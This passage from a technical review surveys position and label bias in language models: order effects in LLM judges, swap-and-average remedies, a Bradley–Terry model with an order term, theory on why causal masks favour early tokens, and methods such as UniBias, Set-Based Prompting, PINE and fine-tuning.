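| GPT-OSS-120b | below | 11.3% | 12.3% | 23.7% | −1.0 |

In seven of the eight settings, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, which is the first summary when the article is above and the second when it is below. In one of the seven, GPT-OSS-120b with the article below, the difference was a single point, which chance could easily produce.

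The last column gives better support for the adjacency effect. Moving the article from top to bottom shifted all four judges towards the second summary. GPT-4o-mini, the one exception to the pattern, preferred the second summary in both layouts, but much more strongly when it was next to the article. Each judge seems to combine its own position preference with a bias towards the summary next to the article.

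Carrying a label such as "recency-biased" from one task to another is risky. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Layout also affects judges differently. Placing the article above the summaries nearly halved GPT-5-mini's flip rate but raised DeepSeek-V3.1's from 33% to 53%.

### Position as a fallback

Zarei and colleagues' interpretation is that when capable models write summaries of equal length, the judge has almost nothing to tell them apart but must still pick a winner, so it falls back on position.

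Several of their results fit this account. When they let the judges declare ties and asked about each criterion separately, the judges mostly called the summaries equally fluent, and the median rate of disagreement between the two orders on fluency was 4.0%. On informativeness, where a judge has to weigh different selections of facts against each other, the median was 42.7%. Pairs that judges called equal in both orders were also somewhat more alike in content than pairs for which they named winners.

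The verdicts that survived the swap were also coherent. The researchers looked at sets of three summaries of one article for which a judge had named a consistent winner in all three pairs. In at most 1.7% of these sets, the judge preferred the first summary to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. So the judges do respond to content when they can detect a difference.

Other results are harder to reconcile with the idea that position is a fallback. If position decides when two summaries are hard to tell apart, flips should be concentrated among the most similar pairs, but the pairs that flipped were barely more similar than the rest. Their average similarity was 0.876, compared with 0.868 for the others, on a scale where 1 means identical. Zarei and colleagues answer that all the pairs were close to paraphrases, so none offered a clear choice. That may be right, but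 then the experiment had no clearly unequal pairs on which to test the idea. Similarly worded summaries can also differ in quality, and the study has no human verdicts to show which pairs were equal.

DeepSeek-V3.1's results are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that a judge relies on position only because it has to choose. In prompts with the article above the summaries, it chose "Equal" on only one of 1,200 pairs when offered that option, and its flip rate rose from 53.2% to 69.8%.

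### Allowing ties and reflecting first

Developers can train a judge to be consistent, but several other remedies don't change the model. Adding an "Equal" option is not a reliable remedy on its own, because it raised total disagreement between the two orders in six of the eight settings. Total disagreement includes cases where the judge declares a tie in one order and picks a winner in the other.

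Zarei and colleagues had more success when they combined the option with reflection. The judge first reads each summary separately and writes a short assessment of its factual consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency, without scoring it or naming a winner. It then compares the two summaries on each criterion, with both assessments in the prompt. The assessments are the same in both orders because the judge writes each one without seeing the other summary.

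The table shows total disagreement between the two orders. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which the full method picked the same winner in both orders.

| Judge | Article | One overall verdict, no ties | By criterion, no aids | With "Equal" | With reflection | With both | Same winner twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | above | 28.0% | 73.8% | 44.7% | 61.6% | 36.0% | 13.4% |
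| GPT-4o-mini | below | 45.9% | 82.2% | 61.1% | 63.2% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | above | 27.1% | 40.3% | 32.1% | 26.7% | 18.2% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | below | 48.6% | 49.9% | 52.8% | 34.5% | 27.8% | 13.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | above | 25.2% | 32.8% | 19.1% | 40.9% | 11.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | below | 23.7% | 34.1% | 21.8% | 39.2% | 12.1% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | above | 53.2% | 40.3% | 35.6% | 45.1% | 18.1% | 23.2% |
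| DeepSeek-V3.1 | below | 32.7% | 37.5% | 48.0% | 30.9% | 13.0% | 29.2% |

The combination reduced disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with judging by criterion without either aid. That is a generous baseline, because judging by criterion had itself increased disagreement in seven of the eight settings. Compared with a single overall verdict, the reduction was 21% to 66% in seven settings, and in the eighth, GPT-4o-mini with the article above, disagreement rose from 28% to 36%. (The comparison is rough, since one method gives four verdicts per pair and the other gives one.)

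Much of the new agreement consists of ties. The judges answered "Equal" in both orders in 51% to 67% of the comparisons and named the same winner twice in only 9% to 29%. When GPT-4o-mini named a winner in both orders, it chose the same position, and therefore a different answer, 42% to 51% of the time, which is about what random choice would produce. For GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1 this share was 7% to 21%, so their verdicts are more informative when they name a winner in both orders.

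The evidence is also stronger for the "Equal" option than for reflection. When models judged by criterion, adding the option reduced strict reversals by more than the researchers' estimate of noise in all 16 comparisons, while adding reflection did so in only 6 of 16. Reflection adds relatively few calls in this design because each assessment is used in several comparisons. For every 2,400 comparison calls, a judge needs 800 more to write the assessments.

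These results do not show that the verdicts became more accurate. The four judges often disagreed with one another even after the researchers combined both orders, and the study did not test whether reflection brings a judge closer to human preferences.

### Judging both orders

The most common remedy is to run the judge on both orders, which doubles the number of calls. There are two main ways to combine the results. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues count a win only if the same answer wins in both orders, and otherwise declare a tie. Wang and colleagues average each answer's scores across the two orders. Suppose answer X scores 8 to Y's 7 when X comes first, but 6 to Y's 8 when Y comes first. The first rule gives a tie, while the second gives Y the win by 7.5 to 7.

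A cheaper alternative is to randomize the order and run the judge once, which turns most of the bias into noise.

Wang and colleagues compared several methods with the majority verdict of three human annotators, who could also call a tie. The costs are for all 80 questions.

| Method | GPT-4, agreement | GPT-4, cost | ChatGPT, agreement | ChatGPT, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first, then explanation | 52.7% | $2.00 | 44.4% | $0.10 |
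| Explanation first | 56.5% | $2.00 | 52.6% | $0.10 |
| Explanation first, three samples | 58.7% | $3.19 | 53.2% | $0.17 |
| Explanation first, six samples | 60.9% | $6.38 | 55.6% | $0.34 |
| Explanation first, three samples in each order | 62.5% | $6.38 | 58.7% | $0.34 |
| The same, with people deciding 20% of the questions | 73.8% | $23.10 | 71.3% | $18.30 |

The fourth and fifth methods each use six samples and cost the same, so the difference between them is the effect of the swap. That effect is 1.6 points for GPT-4 and 3.1 for ChatGPT, or between one and three questions out of 80. Most of the improvement came from explaining first and taking more samples.

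The last row overstates the method's performance. The three annotators' majority vote decided the questions that the method passed to people and also served as the answer key, so those answers always counted as correct. A single annotator agreed with the majority 71.7% of the time on average.

Whether to call a disagreement a tie depends on the data. Soumik tested the rule of calling disagreements ties on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, which people sometimes judged equal, and on 200 from LLMBar, where one answer is always better but the other has superficial appeal. The table shows agreement with the human labels. The combined method uses both orders, step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria.

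| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | Both orders | Reasoning | Combined | LLMBar, one order | Both orders | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 65.2% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 62.3% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
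| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

Judging both orders raised every judge's score slightly on MT-Bench and lowered every judge's score on LLMBar. The loss on LLMBar follows from the scoring. If a judge's verdict flips when the answers are swapped, judging a single order earns half credit on average, but judging both orders earns none, because the flip is recorded as a tie and a tie is never correct on LLMBar. The loss should therefore be about half the flip rate. GPT-4o lost 11.1 points, which implies that it flipped on roughly 22% of the pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 7.5 points, which implies about 15%. These estimates are rough, but they are hard to reconcile with Soumik's conclusion that position bias is negligible, unless most of the flips were random.

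The combined method gave its best result on MT-Bench, 71.0%, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, at about a tenth of a cent per comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% at fifteen times the price. On LLMBar, however, the same method lowered Llama 3.3's score by 13 points.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Asking for the explanation first adds little to the cost. In the 2023 test, it raised agreement with people by 3.8 points for GPT-4 and 8.2 points for ChatGPT. In Soumik's tests, it raised agreement by 13 points for Claude Sonnet 4 on LLMBar, but the gain for most of the other judges was 4 points or less.

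The evidence is mixed on whether methods that improve agreement also reduce position bias. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared a model's judgments of the same pair in both orders. Judging without written reasoning always reduced the average squared difference, which gives most weight to large discrepancies, even where it increased the average absolute difference. Written reasoning thus produced more cases of extreme position bias. But when the judge had to rank a whole list, a method that compared the answers in intermediate steps had the least bias, so reasoning may help with harder comparisons.

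In Soumik's test, reasoning and scoring by criteria made verdicts agree more often when the answers were swapped. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged both orders, 32.8% of the pairs ended in ties with a plain prompt, compared with 12.5% with a prompt that combined the two methods.

Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% in 2023, but the longer prompts made each call four times as expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues chose not to use them, partly because a more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate.

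### A statistical model with an order term

If the aim is to rank systems rather than to settle individual pairs, a statistical model can estimate the order effect and remove it. *DIAL*, which Cai and colleagues published in September 2026, assumes for each judge that

log(p / (1 − p)) = s_i − s_j + a·b

Here p is the probability that the judge prefers the answer from system i to the answer from system j, and s_i and s_j are the scores the judge implicitly gives the two systems. The value of a is 1 if system i's answer comes first and −1 if it comes second, and b is the judge's order effect, which is positive if the judge favours the first answer. Without the last term, this is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from the results of their matches.

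Suppose system X is 1 point better than system Y, and the judge's bias toward the first answer, b, is also 1 point. The judge prefers X 88% of the time when X comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. The average is 69%, but without any order effect it would be 73%. Averaging the two orders therefore gives the right winner but understates the margin.

It also makes the margins inconsistent. The averages correspond to a difference of 0.80 points between X and Y and 0.80 between Y and Z, so X and Z should differ by 1.60, but their average corresponds to 1.67. No single set of scores fits all three averages, so Cai and colleagues estimate b directly instead of averaging the two orders.

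The estimate doesn't require judging every pair in both orders. If a judge sees X before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X, the three score differences add up to zero, leaving 3b. In a test on three sets of human preferences, Cai and colleagues kept all the judgments in one order but only 5% of those in the other. The rankings with an order term stayed stable, while those without one deteriorated. A developer could therefore correct a ranking with a few extra calls instead of doubling the total.

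The researchers collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges, whose order effects differed in size and direction. *DIAL* also uses a limited number of human verdicts to adjust the judges' shared ranking, because even a judge without position bias can have different preferences from people.

The model has two weaknesses. It leaves out ties, which made up 6.6% to 11.1% of the judgments, although a judge may declare ties more often in one order than in the other. It also assumes that a judge's order effect is the same for every question, whereas GPT-4's consistency in 2023 ranged from 36% to 86% depending on the subject. In a simulation where the effect varied from pair to pair, the rank correlation between the estimated and true scores fell from 0.98 to 0.93.

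The equation offers another explanation for why close answers flip more often. With b = 1, swapping two answers whose scores differ by 0.2 lowers the higher-scoring answer's probability of winning from 77% to 31%, which reverses the likely winner. If the scores differ by 3, the probability falls only from 98% to 88%. Because a constant bias towards one slot can produce this pattern, the pattern alone does not show that judges turn to position when they cannot tell which answer is better.

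### An audit of investment choices

Swapping also works for decisions that have no correct answer. In *Tracing Positional Bias in Financial Decision-Making*, Dimino, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from 2024, which of two companies was the better investment. They used every pair of 18 large American technology and media companies, in both orders, and ten criteria such as growth, dividends and risk. The models had to reply with only the company's stock symbol, so a preference for "A" or "B" could not affect the choice.

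For each company, they compared the probability that the model would choose it when it was listed first and when it was listed second. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, being listed first typically added between 62 and 83 percentage points, depending on the criterion. For the 7-billion model the range was 23 to 83 points, so a single answer from either model would have reflected the order of the names more than the companies themselves.

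The 14-billion model was much less sensitive. The typical shift was below 8 points for nine of the ten criteria, and for two of them it slightly favoured the second company. For risk, coming first still added 28 points. Dimino and colleagues suggest that ambiguous terms such as "volatility" and "exposure" make the bias on this criterion persist in larger models. But when they put the criterion before the company names instead of after them, the estimate for risk dropped to 6 points, with a confidence interval from 1 to 34. The bias may therefore depend as much on the wording of the question as on its subject.

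## Explanations from theory and from inside the model

Researchers trace position bias to the design of the transformer and the text it learns from. Label bias, such as a preference for "A" over "B", must come from training, because the design treats both letters alike.

### Why a causal mask favours early tokens

Three tokens are enough to show how the design matters. Suppose every token divides its attention evenly between itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the first token's vector contains only its own information, the second token's is an even mixture of two, and the third token's is an even mixture of all three. In the next layer the third token again averages the three vectors, which are now mixtures themselves:

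1/3 × (1, 0, 0) + 1/3 × (1/2, 1/2, 0) + 1/3 × (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) = (11/18, 5/18, 2/18)

Although attention was even in both layers, the first token now makes up 61% of the last token's vector because it contributes to all three vectors in the average. The third token contributes only to its own vector.

Real transformers also have residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, so every token keeps part of its old vector. The table shows the percentage makeup of the last token's vector with attention alone and with layers that keep half of the old vector.

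| Layers | Attention only: 1st token | 2nd | 3rd | Half kept: 1st token | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 17 | 17 | 67 |
| 2 | 61 | 28 | 11 | 32 | 24 | 44 |
| 3 | 79 | 18 | 4 | 45 | 25 | 30 |
| 4 | 89 | 10 | 1 | 56 | 24 | 20 |

With two layers and residual connections, the weights on the first, second and last tokens are 23/72, 17/72 and 32/72, which form the same U shape as the curve from the document experiments. By the fourth layer, the last token has less weight than the second, and only the first token still has an advantage. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives formulas for these weights for any number of tokens and layers.

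### The theorem and its assumptions

Wu and colleagues proved that the drift towards the first token does not depend on even attention. Their proof covers networks with one attention computation per layer and no residual connections. It also assumes that the query and key matrices stay below a fixed size in every layer, and that the value matrices don't inflate the vectors without limit as layers accumulate. Under these conditions, every attention weight that the mask allows stays above some minimum ε. If P_t(j) is the share of a token's context that comes from token j at depth t, then for every j after the first

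P_t(j) ≤ C (1 − (j − 1)ε)^t

where C is a constant. The right-hand side shrinks to zero as t grows, so in the limit the whole context comes from the first token. The reason is that softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero. In each layer, token j draws at least ε from each of the j − 1 tokens before it, whereas the first token can draw only on itself.

Other masks change how fast the context converges or which tokens it converges on. If each token can attend only to a fixed number of preceding tokens, the context still converges on the first token, but more slowly. If all tokens can attend to a shared prefix, the context converges on the prefix as a whole.

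Positional encodings that weaken attention with distance pull the other way. With a decay mask, which subtracts m for every token of distance, Wu and colleagues show that a token x places back receives a weight roughly proportional to

(number of ways to choose x items from t + x) × e^(−mx)

The first factor counts the routes by which information can travel that distance in t layers, and it grows with x. The second shrinks with x. Their product peaks at

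x* = t / (e^m − 1)

With 24 layers, the weight peaks at a distance x* of about 228 tokens back when m = 0.1 and 37 tokens back when m = 0.5. Doubling the number of layers doubles x*. If the prompt is shorter than x*, the weight is greatest at the start.

According to the same analysis, rotary encoding has a similar but much weaker effect because its slowest rotation is about one ten-thousandth of a radian per token. This result assumes models rely on the slowly rotating dimensions.

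### Adding residual connections

The theorem predicts a collapse onto the first token, but deep language models make good use of the end of a prompt. Wu and colleagues called this mismatch an open problem. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) resolves it by including residual connections. Let λ_t be the share of layer t's result that comes from attention rather than from the old vector. Under boundedness assumptions like those above, the context collapses onto the first token if the sum of all λ_t is infinite, but not if it is finite. A fixed share of one half still leads to collapse, as the right half of the table suggests.

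They then measured λ_t in each layer of ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion weights, and predicted how much each position would influence the next token. They measured error as the average distance that influence would have to move for the prediction to match the measurement, as a fraction of the prompt's length. Over three collections of text, the error averaged 0.62 with attention alone, 0.60 with the share fixed at one half, and 0.09 with the measured shares. When they strengthened or weakened the attention part of six models, the theory predicted the direction of the change in all 24 comparisons.

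Chowdhury objects that shares measured in trained models mix the effects of design with those of training, and so examined a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights. The influence of the 2,048 input tokens on the final state already formed a lopsided U. Removing the rotary encoding made almost no difference (a rank correlation of 0.99). The pretrained version also had the U, along with sharp peaks where one document ended and the next began.

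Influence here means how much the output changes when a token's vector changes slightly. It differs from accuracy, since an untrained model has a U-shaped influence curve but can't answer any questions. Both papers acknowledge this difference, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to retrieval failures for future work. The difference matters because recent models with a causal mask show much smaller position effects in document tests than GPT-3.5-Turbo did, although their test was easier.

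### What the training data contribute

The simplest explanation from data is that a model learns to prefer certain answer letters because they are correct more often in its training text. If so, models trained on different mixtures of data should favour different letters. Consistent with this, Choi and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B leaned towards "D" and Bloomz, another open model, towards "A", although both use a causal mask.

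Models may also learn selection bias from human answers in their training data. Choi and colleagues point to survey research in which respondents favour the first option on paper and the last when someone reads the options aloud, and to similar effects of name order on ballots. The researchers present this explanation as a possibility, and concede that nobody has established which properties of the data cause selection bias or why model families prefer different letters.

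Long documents have conventions of their own. News reports open with the main facts and research papers close with conclusions, so a model that learns to predict such text gains more from the two ends than from the middle. (Retrievers, the models that search for documents, can likewise learn to favour whichever positions held the answers in their training data.)

In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) attribute the U-shaped curve to what training requires a model to retrieve. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion weights from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns, using tasks from research on human memory.

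In free recall, the model has to repeat the whole list in any order, so every position matters equally. In the running span task, it has to repeat only the last n items, with n between 1 and 7, so it needs the final item every time but the seventh from the end only one time in seven.

| Training task | Result |
|---|---|
| Free recall | Nearly perfect recall, usually starting with the first item and moving forward |
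| Running span | Better recall of items closer to the end |
| Both together | U-shaped accuracy in both GPT-2 models; nearly perfect recall in the Llama model, which started from either end |

The recency effect follows from the task, since the model gets the most practice recalling the last items. Primacy is harder to explain, because free recall gives the first items no extra weight. Salvatore and colleagues therefore trained two other kinds of network on free recall. A recurrent network, which has no attention mask but reads from left to right, also recalled the start of the list best. T5, whose encoder lets every item attend to every other, was about equally likely to begin recall anywhere in the list. On this evidence, primacy requires both a task that tests memory for all items equally and left-to-right processing.

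They also disrupted attention sinks, which are early tokens that receive a large share of attention whatever their content. When they switched off parts of the layers with the strongest sinks, the primacy effect disappeared and recall fell across the whole list, but performance on the running span task did not change significantly.

These experiments show that a mixture of retrieval demands can produce the U, but they don't show that ordinary text contains that mixture. For free recall alone, "primacy" in the GPT-2 and Llama models refers to where recall starts, because accuracy was almost perfect throughout. The Llama model had a much weaker U than the GPT-2 models, even on a version of the task closer to normal text prediction, which fits the small gaps in recent large models.

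### Telling the accounts apart

If the architecture causes position bias, the bias should favour the same positions in every causal transformer, grow with depth, and persist after training on examples whose answers are spread evenly across positions. If the training data cause it, the bias should follow the positions favoured in the training examples and also appear in networks without a causal mask. Distinguishing these explanations requires varying the architecture and the data independently.

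Wu and colleagues had small attention networks read eight labelled items and give the label that belonged to a ninth. When the matching item was equally likely to be in any position, networks with a causal mask still favoured early positions, and more so with more layers. A decay mask reduced this preference considerably and rotary encoding slightly. The network's design can therefore create a bias even when the data favours no position.

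Wu and colleagues also trained two-layer networks on data in which the match was always the first or the last item. Networks with positional encoding learned to favour both ends, with or without a causal mask. A network with a causal mask but no positional encoding learned to favour only the beginning. This U-shaped preference for both ends did not appear when the match was spread evenly across positions, or with the other skews they tried.

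In these networks, the design accounted for primacy, while the training data accounted for the U-shaped pattern. MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* names training data as a contributing cause but doesn't say that the U-shaped result depended on it. It also quotes Wu's advice that developers who know their data are biased should fine-tune the model as well as adjust its design.

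Evidence from a full-sized model also suggests that training can counteract the position bias that comes from a model's design. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed Hunyuan-A13B, a Tencent model, as its pretraining continued on long texts, and measured perplexity, which is lower the more probability a model gives to the correct answer. In prompts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, perplexity was at first especially high when the relevant sentence lay 30% to 80% of the way through, but this excess shrank substantially as training went on. Chowdhury likewise describes the U as a baseline that training has to overcome, not as a limit.

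No comparable experiment is needed to rule out the mask as the cause of letter preferences. We don't yet know which training data produce them, but a developer could test this by training copies of a model on the same questions, with a different letter as the majority answer for each copy.

### Components that push a label

Other researchers look for the bias inside trained models. Each layer of a transformer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel, and then a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. The feed-forward network's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, with weights that depend on the input. Researchers can see which tokens one of these vectors, or a head's output, makes more likely by multiplying it by the model's output matrix.

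*UniBias* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) applied this technique to Llama 2 7B. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the feed-forward vectors taken together favoured "A" even without any input. A separate attention head favoured the first option, whichever answer was correct. The first option is normally "A", so both usually favour the same option. The researchers call the head's preference a position bias because it persisted when they reordered the options. But if the letters stayed in alphabetical order, the head may have been following the letter "A".

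Their evidence on worked examples is clearer. In a test with film reviews, one head in layer 16 always attended most to the last example in the prompt, even after the researchers reversed the examples. Another head in the same layer attended mostly to the example whose label matched the new review. Its attention alone would have classified 35 of 40 reviews correctly.

UniBias removes a component if it strongly affects the labels, favours some labels over others, and has an effect that hardly varies with the input. It uses a small set of examples to find the thresholds for these conditions that make the average label scores most even. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 2 7B with one worked example per label.

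| Change to the model | ARC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 41.7% |
| Contextual calibration of the output | 53.1% | 43.7% |
| Biased feed-forward vectors removed | 51.9% | 42.6% |
| Biased attention heads removed | 53.0% | 44.7% |
| Both removed | 53.1% | 44.8% |

Nearly all of the gain on these two tests comes from the attention heads. Removing the feed-forward vectors left accuracy on ARC unchanged, so a component can visibly favour "A" without greatly reducing the model's accuracy. Contextual calibration, which only rescales the output, did as well as UniBias on ARC. Across all twelve datasets, most of which are not multiple-choice exams, UniBias raised average accuracy from 67.1% to 70.5%.

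In *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues found traces of position in the token vectors. These traces come from the causal mask and add to the information from the positional encoding. Rescaling a single dimension of the vectors improved performance on long prompts by up to 15.2%.

### Pruning the output weights

Choi and colleagues looked for bias at the end of the network. They asked Llama 3 8B 32 questions, each with its options in different orders. For each question, they subtracted the average internal vector for the orders the model answered correctly from the average for those it answered incorrectly. They then averaged these differences across the questions to get a "bias vector" b. It was largest in the final layers, just before the output matrix W turns the last vector into a score for every token.

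Their method, Bias Node Pruning, calculates for each row i of W

score(i) = Σ_j b_i × W_ij, with j ranging over the whole vocabulary

and sets the rows with the highest scores to zero. They pruned 32 rows in Llama 3 and Mistral, and 128 in Bloomz. The paper puts this at 0.002% of the weights, although 32 rows with an entry for each of Llama 3's 128,256 tokens come to about 0.05%.

They also tried adding "I don't know" to the options and ignoring its probability when reading off the answer. The next table gives the results on ARC. CKLD compares how often a model picks each letter with how often that letter is correct, and it is zero when the frequencies match.

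| Model | Accuracy, unchanged | Pruned | "I don't know" added | CKLD, unchanged | Pruned | "I don't know" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 52.3% | 56.7% | 60.7% | 0.494 | 0.302 | 0.231 |
| Bloomz 7B | 43.9% | 46.8% | 48.9% | 0.283 | 0.191 | 0.147 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.4% | 67.2% | 69.8% | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.019 |

Pruning helped two of the models and had almost no effect on Mistral, which was the least biased initially. The extra option helped all three models more than pruning did. A bias vector from one set of questions also worked on other sets, sometimes better than the vectors derived from those sets, so the vector captures something more general than the content of particular questions.

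It is less clear that the vector represents a letter preference, because it separates wrong answers from right ones and can include any other difference between them, such as uncertainty. The formula for choosing rows is also poorly suited to its purpose. It sums over the whole vocabulary, which measures a shift common to every token's score rather than the difference between "A" and "D", and a common shift leaves all probabilities unchanged.

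How the answer was read mattered more than the pruning. When Choi and colleagues matched Llama 3's written reply to the options instead of comparing letter probabilities, the unaltered model scored 65.7% on ARC, with a CKLD of only 0.007. Its written answers therefore lacked most of the imbalance that pruning reduced. But the same method lowered Mistral's accuracy from 67.4% to 55.2%.

### Giving every option the same position

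Another approach changes the computation so that order cannot affect it. Averaging a model's answers over all orders achieves this for any model, but with twenty documents this would take more than 10^18 calls. Two other methods need only one pass through the network and no training.

McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, introduced Set-Based Prompting, which makes two changes:

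- Every option starts at the same position number. If the question ends at position 10, each option begins at 11, and the text after the list continues from the end of the longest option.
- The mask blocks attention between options. A token in "Sydney" can draw on the question and on earlier tokens of its own option, but not on "Canberra".

Order affects a transformer only through the mask and the positional encoding, because attention adds up its inputs and a sum is the same in any order. Once both are changed so that neither depends on which option comes first, the first layer computes the same vectors for each option, and for the text after the options, in every order. Each later layer then receives the same inputs and produces the same vectors, so the final output is also the same.

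The guarantee comes with a loss of accuracy. For most of the models tested, accuracy with Set-Based Prompting lay within the range that reordering the options produced in the unmodified model. Llama 3 did worse. Its accuracy on MMLU was about as low as with the worst of the 24 orders, and the chat version's accuracy on common-sense questions fell below its range.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest three reasons. The network does less computation, it cannot interpret one option in light of another, and it receives inputs unlike any in its training, a problem they expected fine-tuning to reduce. A test with ten documents points to the same trade-off. Splitting the documents into a few parallel groups, which kept part of the order, worked better than treating all ten as unordered.

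### Letting documents attend to each other

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced PINE, which keeps the attention between documents that Set-Based Prompting removes. Documents can attend to each other in both directions, but the tokens within a document still attend only backwards. Without that restriction, the model would lose the word order inside each document.

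The documents still need position numbers, and PINE assigns these by relevance:

1. For each document, the method computes its attention to every other document without any positional encoding, and averages over the length of the document receiving the attention.
2. It sorts the others by this score and gives the most relevant the closest position. The document doing the attending always counts as the last.
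3. It applies the positional encoding with these new numbers and computes attention as usual.

If document 1 gives more attention to document 2 than to document 3, the method orders the documents 3, 2, 1 for document 1. The order may be different for document 2, and the method sorts the documents separately for the tokens after the list. The scores depend on the documents' content, not their positions in the prompt, so the sorting is the same for any input order. As with Set-Based Prompting, each layer passes this property on to the next, as long as the method is used in every layer and head.

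Dividing by length was necessary. In early trials without it, longer documents received higher scores, so a length bias replaced the models' position bias.

PINE needs more computation than ordinary attention. The extra work grows in proportion to n·k·log k for n tokens and k documents, mostly because of the sorting. But PINE avoids the loss of context that comes from isolating the documents. That loss badly hurt PCW, an earlier method that isolates them, when models had to write text. With PINE, models gained 8 to 10 points at judging which of two pieces of reasoning was better, and Llama 3 70B outperformed the versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o that the researchers compared it with.

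Like Set-Based Prompting, PINE requires access to the inside of the model, so customers of a hosted model cannot add it themselves.

### Why label bias remains

Neither method removes label bias, because a label is part of an option's content. In the example with Canberra and Sydney, both methods guarantee that a model gives the same reply to "A. Canberra, B. Sydney" and to "B. Sydney, A. Canberra". The guarantee doesn't cover "B. Canberra, A. Sydney", because changing the labels makes these different options in the computation. A model that always answers "A" gives the same reply in either order, so it satisfies the guarantee despite its label bias.

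McIlroy-Young and colleagues avoided the problem by dropping the labels. They put each option in quotation marks and compared the probabilities of the full answers, which slightly lowered accuracy. Putting numbers back raised accuracy but removed the guarantee, because an option that moves up the list gets a different number.

The same limit applies to judges. If a prompt calls two answers "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", PINE removes the effect of their order but not a preference for one of the names, such as Claude-v1 had in 2023. Preference for a label could be the larger part of the problem in multiple-choice questions, since Zheng and colleagues attribute selection bias mainly to the letters. A tester who wants to keep the letters has to correct for them separately, for example with PriDe.

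## Supervised fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions

Unlike Set-Based Prompting and PINE, which change how a model computes its answer, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The aim is for a single ordinary call to give an answer that does not depend on the order of the options. The models fine-tuned in the studies below all date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest has 13 billion weights.

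### Whether ordinary fine-tuning removes the bias

In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to give the correct letter for each question with the options in their original order. Xue and colleagues did this with about 100,000 MMLU training questions, and both their Llama 2 models remained biased. The position gaps calculated earlier from their results were 20.1 points for the 7B model and 9.8 for the 13B model.

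They suspect the training data causes the bias, because the bias was smaller on CSQA, where the correct answers are spread almost evenly over five letters. The mean shift there was 1.3 points for the 7B model and 2.8 for the 13B model, compared with 7.7 and 3.8 on MMLU. But MMLU's training answers are also fairly balanced, and the 7B model did best when the answer was A, the rarest letter in them at 22.2%. Both models also got about 80% of the CSQA questions right, so there were fewer uncertain answers that a bias could change.

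In *Set-LLM*, Egressy and Stühmer (2025) found the same problem in five newer models from the Gemma and Llama 3 families. After ordinary fine-tuning, the share of questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options was 3.4 to 31.7 percentage points below its average accuracy. The prompts listed the options without labels, so these gaps must come from the order.

*A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues, 2025), a study of the American bar exam, seems more encouraging. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on practice questions from seven areas of law, then compared how often the models chose each letter with how often it was correct. Before training, Llama 2 chose C too often, and Llama 3 chose both C and D too often. Llama 2's preference almost disappeared with 75 to 125 training questions per area (roughly 520 to 780 in total),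 and Llama 3's preference for D also shrank.

This is consistent with the MMLU result, because Fernandes and colleagues counted how often the model chose each letter but never reordered the options. A model can choose the letters equally often and still change its answers when the options are reordered. Llama 2's average accuracy was only about 36% when its letter counts became balanced, so many of its answers could still have been unstable. They also averaged the differences over several prompt formats and temperatures, so a preference for A in one format could have cancelled a preference for D in another.

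*Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (Liusie, Fathullah and Gales, 2024) shows that a model can give each letter about the same average probability and still be sensitive to the order of the options. The paper measures the average distance between a model's answer probabilities under two different orders of the options, on a scale from 0 (no effect of order) to 1 (a complete change). Llama 2 7B scored 0.67 on RACE++, a set of English reading comprehension questions. Rescaling its probabilities so that every letter received about the same average share reduced the distance only to 0.58.

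Fine-tuning may also balance a model's probabilities without balancing its choices. The training loss rewards a model for matching how often each letter is correct. On questions it cannot answer, a model might give A 28% and the other three letters 24% each. These probabilities are nearly even, but if the most probable letter is taken as the answer, the model chooses A every time.

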